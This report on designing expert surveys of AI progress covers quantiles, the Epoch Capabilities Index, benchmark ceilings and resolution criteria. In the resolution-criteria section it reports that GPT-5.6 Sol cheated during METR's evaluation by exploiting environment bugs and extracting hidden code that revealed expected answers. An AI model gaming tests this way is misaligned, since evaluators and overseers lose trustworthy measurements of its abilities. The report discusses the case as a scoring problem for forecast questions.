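# Designing Survey Questions for Expert Forecasts of AI Capability Progress

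## What a forecast of AI progress has to state

Expert forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) progress are judgements by people who build or study AI about what it will be able to do in the future. Researchers collect many of these forecasts through surveys. Governments, companies and research funders read the results alongside other evidence, such as extrapolated trends, economic models and prediction markets. All of this evidence is noisy. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no established method for making such judgements well, and that AI researchers know the technology but may lack skill at forecasting.

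What readers learn from a survey therefore depends a good deal on its questions. If most respondents answer that progress will speed up, readers learn the direction of change respondents expect, but not how much progress they expect by a given date or how likely they think a much larger or smaller amount is.

One of the two survey series this report cites repeatedly is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs among researchers who publish at top AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

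The Forecasting Research Institute runs the other series, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month, LEAP surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments). The first wave took place in the summer of 2025 and the eighth in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the results of the eighth wave.

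### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast contains a quantity, a date, a direction, a size and a probability for each size. Many published statements contain only some of these. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) forecasts that general-purpose AI will improve across many specialised domains by 2028–2030, and notes that experts disagree about the extent and timing. This forecast gives a direction and a rough date but no size, so it would come true whether the improvement was slight or enormous.

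Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Extending the trend since September 2024, Epoch AI projects a score of 169.9 for a new leading model released on 31 December 2026, with a 90% chance that the score lies between 166.2 and 176.3. To get that interval, Epoch AI refitted the trend line to 500 resampled versions of its data and then allowed for the scatter of individual models around the line. The projection may be wrong, but anyone can check it against the score of the next leading model.

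The quantity being forecast needs the most care, because people who seem to disagree are sometimes forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

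A forecast of direction has to state its point of comparison. A gain of 10 ECI points over the next 12 months would be progress compared with today but a slowdown compared with the recent trend. Two respondents who both expect that gain could truthfully give different answers, one "up" and the other "slower".

A survey designer can fix the date and ask for the size, as in a question about the ECI a year from now, or fix the size by naming a milestone and ask for dates or probabilities. The best-known milestone in ESPAI is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, Grace and colleagues' 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

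Probabilities also come with conditions, which readers tend to drop. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. The LEAP result that circulates most widely, a median date of 2050 for AGI, is conditional as well. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. The dates apply only if that happens: a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the date at which it reaches 50% falls in the later 2050s. (This is a rough conversion, since the median answers to two separate questions need not come from the same person.)

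### Two respondents with the same median

One invented example, used throughout, illustrates the rest of the vocabulary. Respondents A and B forecast how much the best ECI score will rise over the next 12 months. For background, they have Epoch AI's estimates of recent growth. The latest, from data of 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier estimate was about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before that.

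Respondents A and B both think the gain is equally likely to be above or below 16 points. A gives a 10% chance to a gain of 8 points or less and a 10% chance to a gain of more than 24. B gives the same chances to a gain of 14 or less and a gain of more than 18.

These numbers are quantiles. A quantile is the value that a quantity has a stated probability of not exceeding, so 8 is A's 10% quantile and 24 is A's 90% quantile. The 50% quantile is the median. If a respondent gave every quantile, the result would be a curve, the cumulative distribution, which shows for each value the probability that the outcome falls at or below it. Writing G for the gain and F for the curve:

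F(x) = probability that G ≤ x

The curve F can be used to find the probability corresponding to a given gain, or the gain corresponding to a given probability, which is called a quantile. A full forecast of the gain is the whole curve, and each respondent's three numbers are three points on it.

To fill in the rest, assume that both respondents have a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) in mind. In a normal distribution the 90% quantile lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the median, which fixes the width of each curve:

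A: standard deviation = (24 − 16) / 1.2816 = 6.24 points

B: standard deviation = (18 − 16) / 1.2816 = 1.56 points

Now take a gain of 20 points or more, which on Epoch's scale would be over four-fifths of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, covered in a year. It lies 4 points above both medians. With Φ for the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, the probability of reaching it is:

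A: 1 − Φ(4 / 6.24) = 1 − Φ(0.64) = about 26%

B: 1 − Φ(4 / 1.56) = 1 − Φ(2.56) = about 0.5%

| Invented respondent | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance of more than 15 | Chance of 20 or more | Chance of less than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 | 24 | 56% | 26% | 17% |
| B | 14 | 16 | 18 | 74% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

Suppose a survey designer asks A and B whether the best score will rise faster or slower than 15 points a year, and both answer "faster". The balance statistic, which is the percentage answering "faster" minus the percentage answering "slower", is then +100, its maximum. Yet A thinks a gain of 20 points is about fifty times as likely as B does. Asking how sure they are of the direction would also mislead, because B is surer of "faster" than A is but almost rules out a very large gain.

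The two forecasts differ just as much at the lower end. A gives a 10% chance to a gain of 8 points or less, which would be a return to the pace that Epoch measured before April 2024. B's curve puts the chance of that below one in a million. It is doubtful that anyone who gave the quantiles 14 and 18 would endorse that figure, which is as much a reason to question the normal curve as to question B's forecast. Three quantiles determine the middle of a distribution fairly well, but the far tails depend mostly on the shape the analyst chose. The normal curve also gives A a 0.5% chance of a negative gain, although a record score cannot fall unless Epoch revises its old scores. Unlike a normal curve, Epoch's own interval for the end of 2026 is asymmetric, extending 6.4 points above the central value and 3.7 below.

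### Uncertainty, disagreement and calibration

The width of A's curve shows how uncertain A is, while disagreement is how far apart different people's curves are. A and B have the same median, so a chart of medians would show no disagreement between them.

The opposite case is just as easy to misread. Another invented pair of forecasters are each as confident as B, but one has a median of 8 and the other 24. Neither expects a gain anywhere near 16, yet averaging their cumulative distributions gives a curve with a median of 16, a 10% quantile of about 6.7 and a 90% quantile of about 25.3. Those three numbers look much like the forecast of A, a single forecaster centred on 16 and rather unsure. However, the averaged curve gives about a 50% probability of a gain of 20 or more, compared with A's 26%.

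Published results from ESPAI are averages of this kind. Grace and colleagues asked each participant for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a cumulative distribution to each participant's pairs, and averaged the fitted curves. The twenty years between the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI therefore reflect both individual researchers' uncertainty and disagreement among them. Experts can disagree widely. In a 2025 LEAP survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a few famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

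Sampling error is a separate uncertainty about how well the respondents represent the group they came from, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The confidence band around the average HLMI curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, and Grace and colleagues warn that the larger sample explains this. They knew the average opinion more precisely, but the researchers' predictions had not converged. A survey of ten thousand people could measure the average opinion very precisely even if the respondents were very uncertain about when HLMI would arrive.

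One result will hardly settle whether A or B has the better forecast. If the gain turns out to be 19 points, it will fall inside A's range of 8 to 24 and outside B's range of 14 to 18, but B had only 80% confidence in that range and expected to miss one time in five. Comparing the two forecasters requires many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. About one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should occur, and outcomes should exceed the forecaster's 90% quantiles about one time in ten.

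Such a record can build up for forecasts a year ahead but not for AGI, because, as Sarma and colleagues note, AGI has not happened and would happen only once. They add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long and vague ones. The chance to build a record is a reason to include questions like A and B's in a survey mainly about developments decades away, though the answers will be only partial evidence of how reliable the long-range forecasts are.

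### Why planners need the upper tail

Sarma and colleagues write for government agencies, AI companies, investors and research funders. These readers make different decisions, few of which depend on the median alone. Suppose a safeguard costs a fixed sum and would prevent a loss if the best ECI score rose by 20 points or more within the year. On average, the safeguard pays for itself when the loss multiplied by the probability of such a rise exceeds the cost. The loss must therefore exceed about four times the cost if A is right, and about 190 times the cost if B is right. Because the two medians are equal, a planner who saw only medians could not tell these situations apart.

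When the forecast is a date, the early end of the distribution is the urgent one. In the 2023 ESPAI, the 50% date for HLMI was 2047, more than two decades away, but the 10% date was 2027. A reader who looked only at the 50% date would have missed the chance that HLMI was just a few years away.

A recent LEAP question shows how soon a result can approach a median forecast for the end of the year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons, meaning the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. In the wave that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median answers were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the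 survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The medians may still prove close to the truth, but they don't show how likely the same people thought six or ten hours was, which anyone planning for December now wants to know.

Sudden jumps in capability make AI progress harder to forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

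Sarma and colleagues conclude from considerations like these that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability does far more harm than building the means to test for it earlier than needed. They also set out the objections that money and attention spent on a remote scenario are not available for present problems, that badly designed rules favour large firms over small ones, and that the argument from unequal harms, pushed far enough, can justify almost any precaution. A stated probability at least limits how far that argument can be pushed. The safeguard in the example is easy to defend at 26%, but at 0.5% its advocates have to show that the loss would be enormous.

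## Choosing the quantity and its scale

A question about the probability of a large gain in AI capability needs to define "large", and the definition depends on the scale. A gain of twenty means something different in ECI points, in percentage points on a mathematics test and in hours of time horizon. The choice of quantity also affects how well people can forecast it. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues suggest in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that early AI forecasts did badly because most concerned vague targets, such as machine intelligence, for which no measure of progress existed. They cite chess as an exception. In a 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

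### What a gain means

A survey of AI capability can ask about the score on one benchmark, the ECI, a time horizon or the date of a milestone.

| Quantity | What a gain means | Ceiling | Do equal steps mean equal progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The best model solves more of a fixed set of tasks | Usually 100%, or less if some tasks have faulty answers | No, points near the top are harder to gain |
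| ECI | The best model's estimated general capability rises | None | In theory, under the index's statistical model |
| Time horizon | The best model completes longer tasks at the same success rate | None in principle, but the tests run short of long tasks | Not in hours, more nearly in doublings |
| Date of a milestone | The milestone arrives sooner | None, and it may never arrive | No, some years bring more progress than others |

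A benchmark score is the easiest of these to explain and check, but respondents may not know its maximum. On RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts. Models can score above 1, and the theoretical maximums of the seven problems average 1.82. An AI Digest survey asked for the best score at the end of 2025, and some respondents gave answers above 1.82. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, suspects from these respondents' written reasons that they had not considered the maximum. Stating the maximum in the survey would probably have prevented those answers.

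The ECI has no maximum, but its unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on a statistical assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on one scale, using a method similar to the one educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. The essay *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of such a scale, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. People can still forecast the ECI, since the outcome will be a published number, but the objection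 limits what readers can infer from a 20-point gain about anything beyond benchmarks.

A milestone date lets respondents forecast something that no benchmark covers, but someone must eventually decide whether the milestone has arrived. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Testing this directly would take an enormous amount of work, so the Forecasting Research Institute relies on agreement among its panel instead. This makes the question answerable, but the panel could agree well after the capability arrives, and its agreement depends on who its members are. Similar-sounding definitions can also produce very different dates. ESPAI respondents have placed HLMI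 decades before the full automation of labor (FAOL), when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Scores near the ceiling

An increase from 90% to 95% on a benchmark looks like the same gain as one from 50% to 55%. Under the model that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, it represents nearly four times as much progress. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates a model's capability C to its expected score on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α:

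expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI gives the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

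Solving the equation for C gives the number of ECI points behind any change in the score p:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(p / (1 − p))

| Change in ARC-AGI score | Change in error rate | ECI points required |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 50% to 45% | 1.0 |
| 90% to 95% | 10% to 5% | 3.6 |
| 95% to 97.5% | 5% to 2.5% | 3.4 |
| 97.5% to 98.75% | 2.5% to 1.25% | 3.4 |

Near the top of the scale, the error rate is approximately e^(−α(C − D)), so each halving takes about ln(2)/α points, or 3.3 for ARC-AGI. A designer who wants equal steps to mean roughly equal progress can tell respondents that the best model now fails 10% of the tasks and ask what share the best model will fail in 12 months.

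Measuring progress in halvings of the error rate helps only over part of the score range. At lower scores, a halving is a huge step, such as a rise from 20% to 60%. At the very top, faulty tasks limit how far the error rate can fall. If 4% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a flawless model will have an error rate of about 4%, so progress cannot take the rate from 5% to 2.5%. Epoch AI also notes that scores near 0% or 100% are little help in judging which model is more capable, because a wide range of ECI values produces almost the same score. When the best model already scores 97%, the designer would do better to choose a harder benchmark.

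### Quantities that double

A time horizon that grows from one hour to two has doubled, as has one that grows from eight hours to sixteen, but in hours the later gain looks eight times as large. Counting in doublings removes the difference:

number of doublings = log₂(new value / old value)

LEAP's question about METR's time horizon started from 1.5 hours. A respondent who expects two doublings, give or take one, is forecasting 6 hours, with a range of 3 to 12. That range extends 3 hours below the middle value and 6 hours above it. Someone who thinks in hours could easily make the range symmetrical and stop at 9.

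Psychologists have known for fifty years that people underestimate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed participants exponential series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for a pollution index in successive years, and asked them to extrapolate by intuition. Five more steps take that series to about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Steeper series produced larger errors, and graphs produced the same underestimation as numbers. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the answers.

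Later researchers had more success with remedies, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, found that instructing people to avoid the error improved their estimates. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, found that participants underestimated less when they read about doubling times than when they read about growth rates, and that the median participant answered correctly when the question concerned time gained rather than cases avoided. Plotting the data on a logarithmic axis is less promising. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, found that people who saw deaths on a logarithmic axis understood the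 pandemic's course less well, and predicted it less accurately, than people who saw a linear one.

AI researchers regularly use logarithmic charts in their work and may do better than these participants did. Still, asking for doublings in words takes no extra effort, and a designer can print the equivalent in hours next to each answer. Respondents can still choose the wrong growth rate. In AI Digest's survey, many people forecast the revenue of AI companies by assuming that it would double or triple within the year, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew almost fivefold.

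LEAP's medians for the time horizon suggest that the unit could matter to experts too. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would reach 8 hours at the same success rate, and the median expert gave 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings. The two answers imply a doubling time of about seven months until December 2026 and roughly two and a half to three years afterwards. Experts may expect such a sharp slowdown, or the median respondent may differ between the two questions. But some respondents may have felt that 8 hours was a long way from 3.4, and a survey form that showed both answers in doublings would have let them reconsider.

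The ECI behaves somewhat like a count of doublings, so a designer can ask for ECI points directly, without taking a further logarithm. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation still holds, the invented respondents A and B's shared median of 16 points amounts to 3.2 doublings, or a time horizon about 9 times as long. A's range of 8 to 24 points then corresponds to a time horizon about 3 to 28 times as long, and B's range of 14 to 18 points to one about 7 to 12 times as long.

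### Settling the outcome in advance

Even a well-chosen quantity can have two different values at the end of the year. Resolution criteria are the written rules that determine which outcome counts as having happened. Four cases from 2026 show how much question writers have to anticipate when they write these rules.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports two scores for Astra that differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With its reasoning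 effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize regards both figures as valid. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its own developer's tools, and it will publish both from now on. The trouble starts when someone mixes them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes that the outlet's own launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a score from the Standard harness. A survey designer could have seen the problem coming by July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. A designer writing earlier could not have named the Provider Adapter but could have excluded it:

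> The outcome is the highest score on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private set that ARC Prize lists on 31 December 2026, at any reasoning effort and any cost. It includes only scores obtained with the harness that ARC Prize used for its leaderboard when this survey opened.

Under this clause, Astra's score is 62.7%.

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on how the evaluators scored cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's standard method counts detected cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then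 had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest figures are over four and a half doublings apart, which on Epoch AI's rough conversion is more than a year of progress. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. A clause can still choose among them:

> The outcome is METR's highest point estimate of a 50% time horizon on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks by 31 December 2026, with every detected cheating attempt scored as a failure. An estimate counts even if METR attaches a warning to it.

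For GPT-5.6 Sol this gives 11.3 hours. If METR considers a result unreliable, it is better to keep it and print the warning and the interval next to it than to void it. METR's tasks are least reliable for very long horizons, so if unreliable results were voided, analysts would mainly score the years of slow progress, which would disadvantage respondents who had expected fast progress.

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in the middle of the year. A notice dated 11 May in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected set, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of all problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists smaller,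 earlier changes: a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process per problem, in November 2025, and new scores for several models in January 2026 because of faults in two Tier 4 problems. Only 48 of the Tier 4 problems counted towards published scores, so each was worth about 2 percentage points.

> The outcome is the highest score on the private Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI lists on 31 December 2026 from its own tests. The score is for the benchmark version current on that day, including any corrections to problems, removals of problems and new test settings.

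The words "its own tests" matter because Epoch AI has found that OpenAI's results on FrontierMath can differ from Epoch AI's, possibly because OpenAI used more computing power or a different subset of problems. Tying the question to the old version would have kept the quantity constant, but models would have lost marks for disagreeing with wrong answers in the answer key, and Epoch AI might not have tested new models on that version at all. The drawback of using the current version is that people who answered in January were forecasting results on a test in which more than a third of the problems later changed, and anyone publishing their forecasts should mention this.

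A model's ECI score can change even when the model does not. Epoch AI estimates all scores jointly, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported Epoch AI's scores as 161 for Claude Fable 5, the new leader, and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, the scores were 162.5 and 161.7. A survey that opened in June with a starting value of 161 and closed on 1 September would have recorded a gain of about 1.5 points, although no model in the September data beat Claude Fable 5. For B, whose range is only 4 points wide, a revision of that size could decide whether the forecast looks right.

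> The starting score and the final score both come from the table that Epoch AI publishes on the closing date.

With this clause the June-to-September gain is zero.

Criteria also need to cover the case where the quantity being forecast no longer exists. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion during 2025, but OpenAI dropped that category in April and the question ended without an answer. The criteria need a date after which the outcome is final, because results can be revised. Epoch AI changed the result for OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis of the survey.

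### Showing the current value and the trend

Few respondents know the current ECI record by heart. If the survey doesn't give it, a forecast of 175 could come from someone who expects rapid progress or from someone who thinks the record is already 170. Showing the current value removes that ambiguity, but it also anchors people. In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked participants what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Unlike the wheel, a past trend is relevant information, so moving towards it is often sensible. But if everyone moves towards the same number, the survey will understate how much the experts disagree.

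The case for showing the current value is stronger for an unfamiliar index, and the designer can weaken its anchoring effect in several ways. If the question asks for the gain rather than the final score, respondents don't have to add anything to a starting value. The form could also show two past rates, so that respondents have more than one number to start from. One is the recent 14 points a year, which comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The other is the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for the best models without such reasoning. Respondents should also see the uncertainty of the current record, which for Claude Fable 5 was a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI's projection for the end of the year is better left out, because it is itself an answer to a very similar question.

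Every figure shown on the form needs a date. A new METR result overtook LEAP's baseline while the survey was still open, and AI Digest gave its respondents a revenue figure that was already months old. If the value changes during the survey, the designer should keep the original on the form for everyone and record when each person answered. Withholding the baseline makes more sense for milestones decades away, because today's score is little help in predicting when they will be reached. A large survey can show the baseline to a random half of the sample and compare the two groups' forecasts.

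### A full clause for the ECI question

The question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on the prediction market Manifold resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI revises its method or rescales the index, the person who resolves the question uses the latest official scores, and may adjust them if their meaning has changed. It makes sense to plan for such changes, since Epoch AI has announced that it may revisit the two anchors. But forecasters cannot know in advance how someone will use that discretion, and a formula would leave less to judgement.

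For the invented survey of A and B, suppose that the answers are due on 1 November 2026. The question is: "By how many points will the highest ECI score rise between 1 November 2026 and 1 November 2027?" The full clause reads:

1. All scores come from Epoch AI's public table of general ECI scores as it stands on 1 December 2027. The survey team saves a copy on that day. Scores for single fields, such as mathematics or cybersecurity, do not count.
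2. The starting score is the highest score in that table among models with a release date on or before 1 November 2026. The final score is the highest among models with a release date on or before 1 November 2027. Release dates are those that Epoch AI lists.
3. The gain is the final score minus the starting score, to one decimal place. Only the central estimates count, even if their intervals overlap.
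4. New benchmarks, new methods and revised scores for old models are all part of the table and need no correction.
5. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet no longer stands at 130 or GPT-5 no longer stands at 150, the survey team first converts every score: new score = 130 + 20 × (score − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score) / (GPT-5's score − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score).
6. If the table is unavailable on 1 December 2027, the team uses the first one that Epoch AI publishes in the following 60 days. If none appears, or if the table no longer includes both anchor models, the question is void.
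7. Later revisions do not change the outcome.

The month between the two dates in 2027 gives Epoch AI time to score the newest models, since it lists a model only once it has at least four benchmark results. A model released just before the survey opened but scored afterwards raises the starting score, so nobody gets credit for progress that had already happened. Every model that counts towards the starting score also counts towards the final one, so the gain cannot be negative even if Epoch AI revises old scores. An analyst who fits a normal curve to A's answers must therefore cut it off at zero.

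## Questions about direction

Many surveys ask only balance questions, which respondents answer with a direction, such as "faster", "about the same" or "slower", instead of a number. Analysts summarize the answers with the balance statistic, the percentage answering "faster" minus the percentage answering "slower". If 60% of respondents answer "faster", 30% "about the same" and 10% "slower", the balance is +50. The statistic is easy to collect and chart, and readers tend to take a higher balance as a forecast of more progress.

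### Where the balance statistic comes from

Questions about direction come from surveys of consumers and businesses. In 1944 the US Department of Agriculture surveyed consumers about their expectations, in a study that grew into the University of Michigan's Survey of Consumers. A few years later the Ifo institute in Munich started asking manufacturers whether they expected output and prices to rise or fall. The Confederation of British Industry began asking British firms similar questions in 1958.

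The best-known figure built from balances is the University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment. For each of five questions, the university subtracts the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones and adds 100. It then adds up the five results and rescales the total to a 1966 base. One of the questions is whether respondents expect their family to be "better off financially, or worse off, or just about the same" a year from now (Dominitz and Manski, 2003, *How Should We Measure Consumer Confidence (Sentiment)?*).

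The economists Oskar Anderson and Henri Theil gave the subtraction a justification in 1952. Suppose that everyone who answers "faster" expects a gain k points above the reference pace, everyone who answers "slower" expects a gain k points below it, and everyone else expects no difference. Then:

average expected difference = k × balance / 100

A balance of +50 would mean an average of half of k. This works only if everyone who chooses "faster" means the same amount by it, and that amount stays the same from one survey to the next.

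### From three percentages to an average

Carlson and Parkin (1975), in *Inflation Expectations*, dropped the assumption that everyone who gives the same answer expects the same change. In their method, each respondent has an expected value in mind and compares it with a reference. Call the difference x. The respondent answers "about the same" if x lies between −d and +d, "faster" if it is higher and "slower" if it is lower. Across respondents, x follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. With Φ again standing for the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve:

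share answering "slower" = Φ((−d − m) / s)

1 − share answering "faster" = Φ((d − m) / s)

The survey supplies both left-hand sides. Let a be the normal quantile of the share answering "slower", and b the normal quantile of one minus the share answering "faster". Then:

a = (−d − m) / s

b = (d − m) / s

Subtracting a from b leaves 2d/s, and adding them gives −2m/s. Solving for the two unknowns:

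s = 2d / (b − a)

m = −d(a + b) / (b − a)

Two invented surveys with the same balance show what the extra information is worth.

| Faster / same / slower | Balance | a | b | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | +50 | −1.28 | −0.25 | 1.5d | 1.9d |
| 70 / 10 / 20 | +50 | −0.84 | −0.52 | 4.3d | 6.3d |

A chart of balances would show no difference between these surveys, but the average expectation is nearly three times as far above the reference in the 70/10/20 survey. The difference comes from the share answering "about the same". If only 10% of respondents fall inside a band 2d wide, opinions must spread far beyond it. With that much spread and only 20% of opinions below the band, the average must be well above it.

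The standard deviation here describes disagreement between respondents, not anyone's own uncertainty.

### What the conversion assumes

The results are in units of d, which nobody has measured. Suppose the reference is Epoch AI's recent trend of 14 ECI points a year and d is 3 points. The average expected gain is then 18.5 points in the 60/30/10 survey and 26.9 in the 70/10/20 survey. The standard deviation in the second survey is 18.9 points, so a normal curve would imply that about 8% of respondents expect the record score to fall. The record cannot fall under the clause for the ECI question, so the normal curve must be wrong for these answers. A logistic curve is also symmetrical and gives almost the same means (1.5d and 4.1d). An analyst would need a skewed curve, but three percentages are little help in choosing one.

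The estimate is also unstable when few people answer "about the same". If that share falls from 10% to 5% and the balance stays at +50, the answers become 72.5/5/22.5 and the mean doubles to 8.6d. In a survey of 100 people, that drop is only five respondents and could happen by chance. Löffler (1999), in *Refining the Carlson–Parkin Method*, found in simulations that sampling error can be considerable even when the distribution is normal.

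Carlson and Parkin estimated d by choosing the value that made converted expectations of inflation match actual inflation on average over their whole period. This assumes that respondents are right on average. An analyst of an AI survey should not assume this, because readers want to find out whether the experts lean one way, and surveys of AI progress also have no long series to match. Henzel and Wollmershäuser (2005), in *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method*, instead asked respondents to the Ifo World Economic Survey how large a change in inflation they would still count as no change.

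The threshold d also need not be the same for everyone, or for one person over time. *Quantification of Qualitative Firm-Level Survey Data* (Mitchell, Smith and Weale, 2002) found signs that British manufacturers' threshold for reporting a rise or a fall depends on what they reported in the previous survey. Similarly, an AI researcher who has just seen a year of very fast progress might need more progress than before to call the next year "faster".

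The method fails when nobody answers "slower", because the normal quantile of zero is minus infinity and the formulas have no usable value for a. This is the likely outcome if a survey asks AI researchers only whether capabilities will improve, stay the same or get worse over the next year. If 90 out of 100 respondents answer "improve" and 10 answer "stay the same", the method gives no estimate. If one of the 10 switches to "get worse", the mean is 3.5d. An analyst who replaces the zero with an arbitrary 0.5% obtains 3.0d, and one who uses 0.1% obtains 2.4d. If all 100 answer "improve", b is infinite too, and the survey shows only that every respondent expects improvement.

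### Converted balances and numerical answers

The fairest way to test a method for converting directional answers into numbers is to ask the same people for both. *Quantifying survey expectations* (2013) does this with stock market forecasts. The converted forecasts correlated only weakly with the numerical ones, largely because the thresholds for "up" and "down" were unequal and changed over time. Stock returns are a difficult case because they are much more volatile than inflation, but AI benchmark results have also been uneven, and their history is much shorter.

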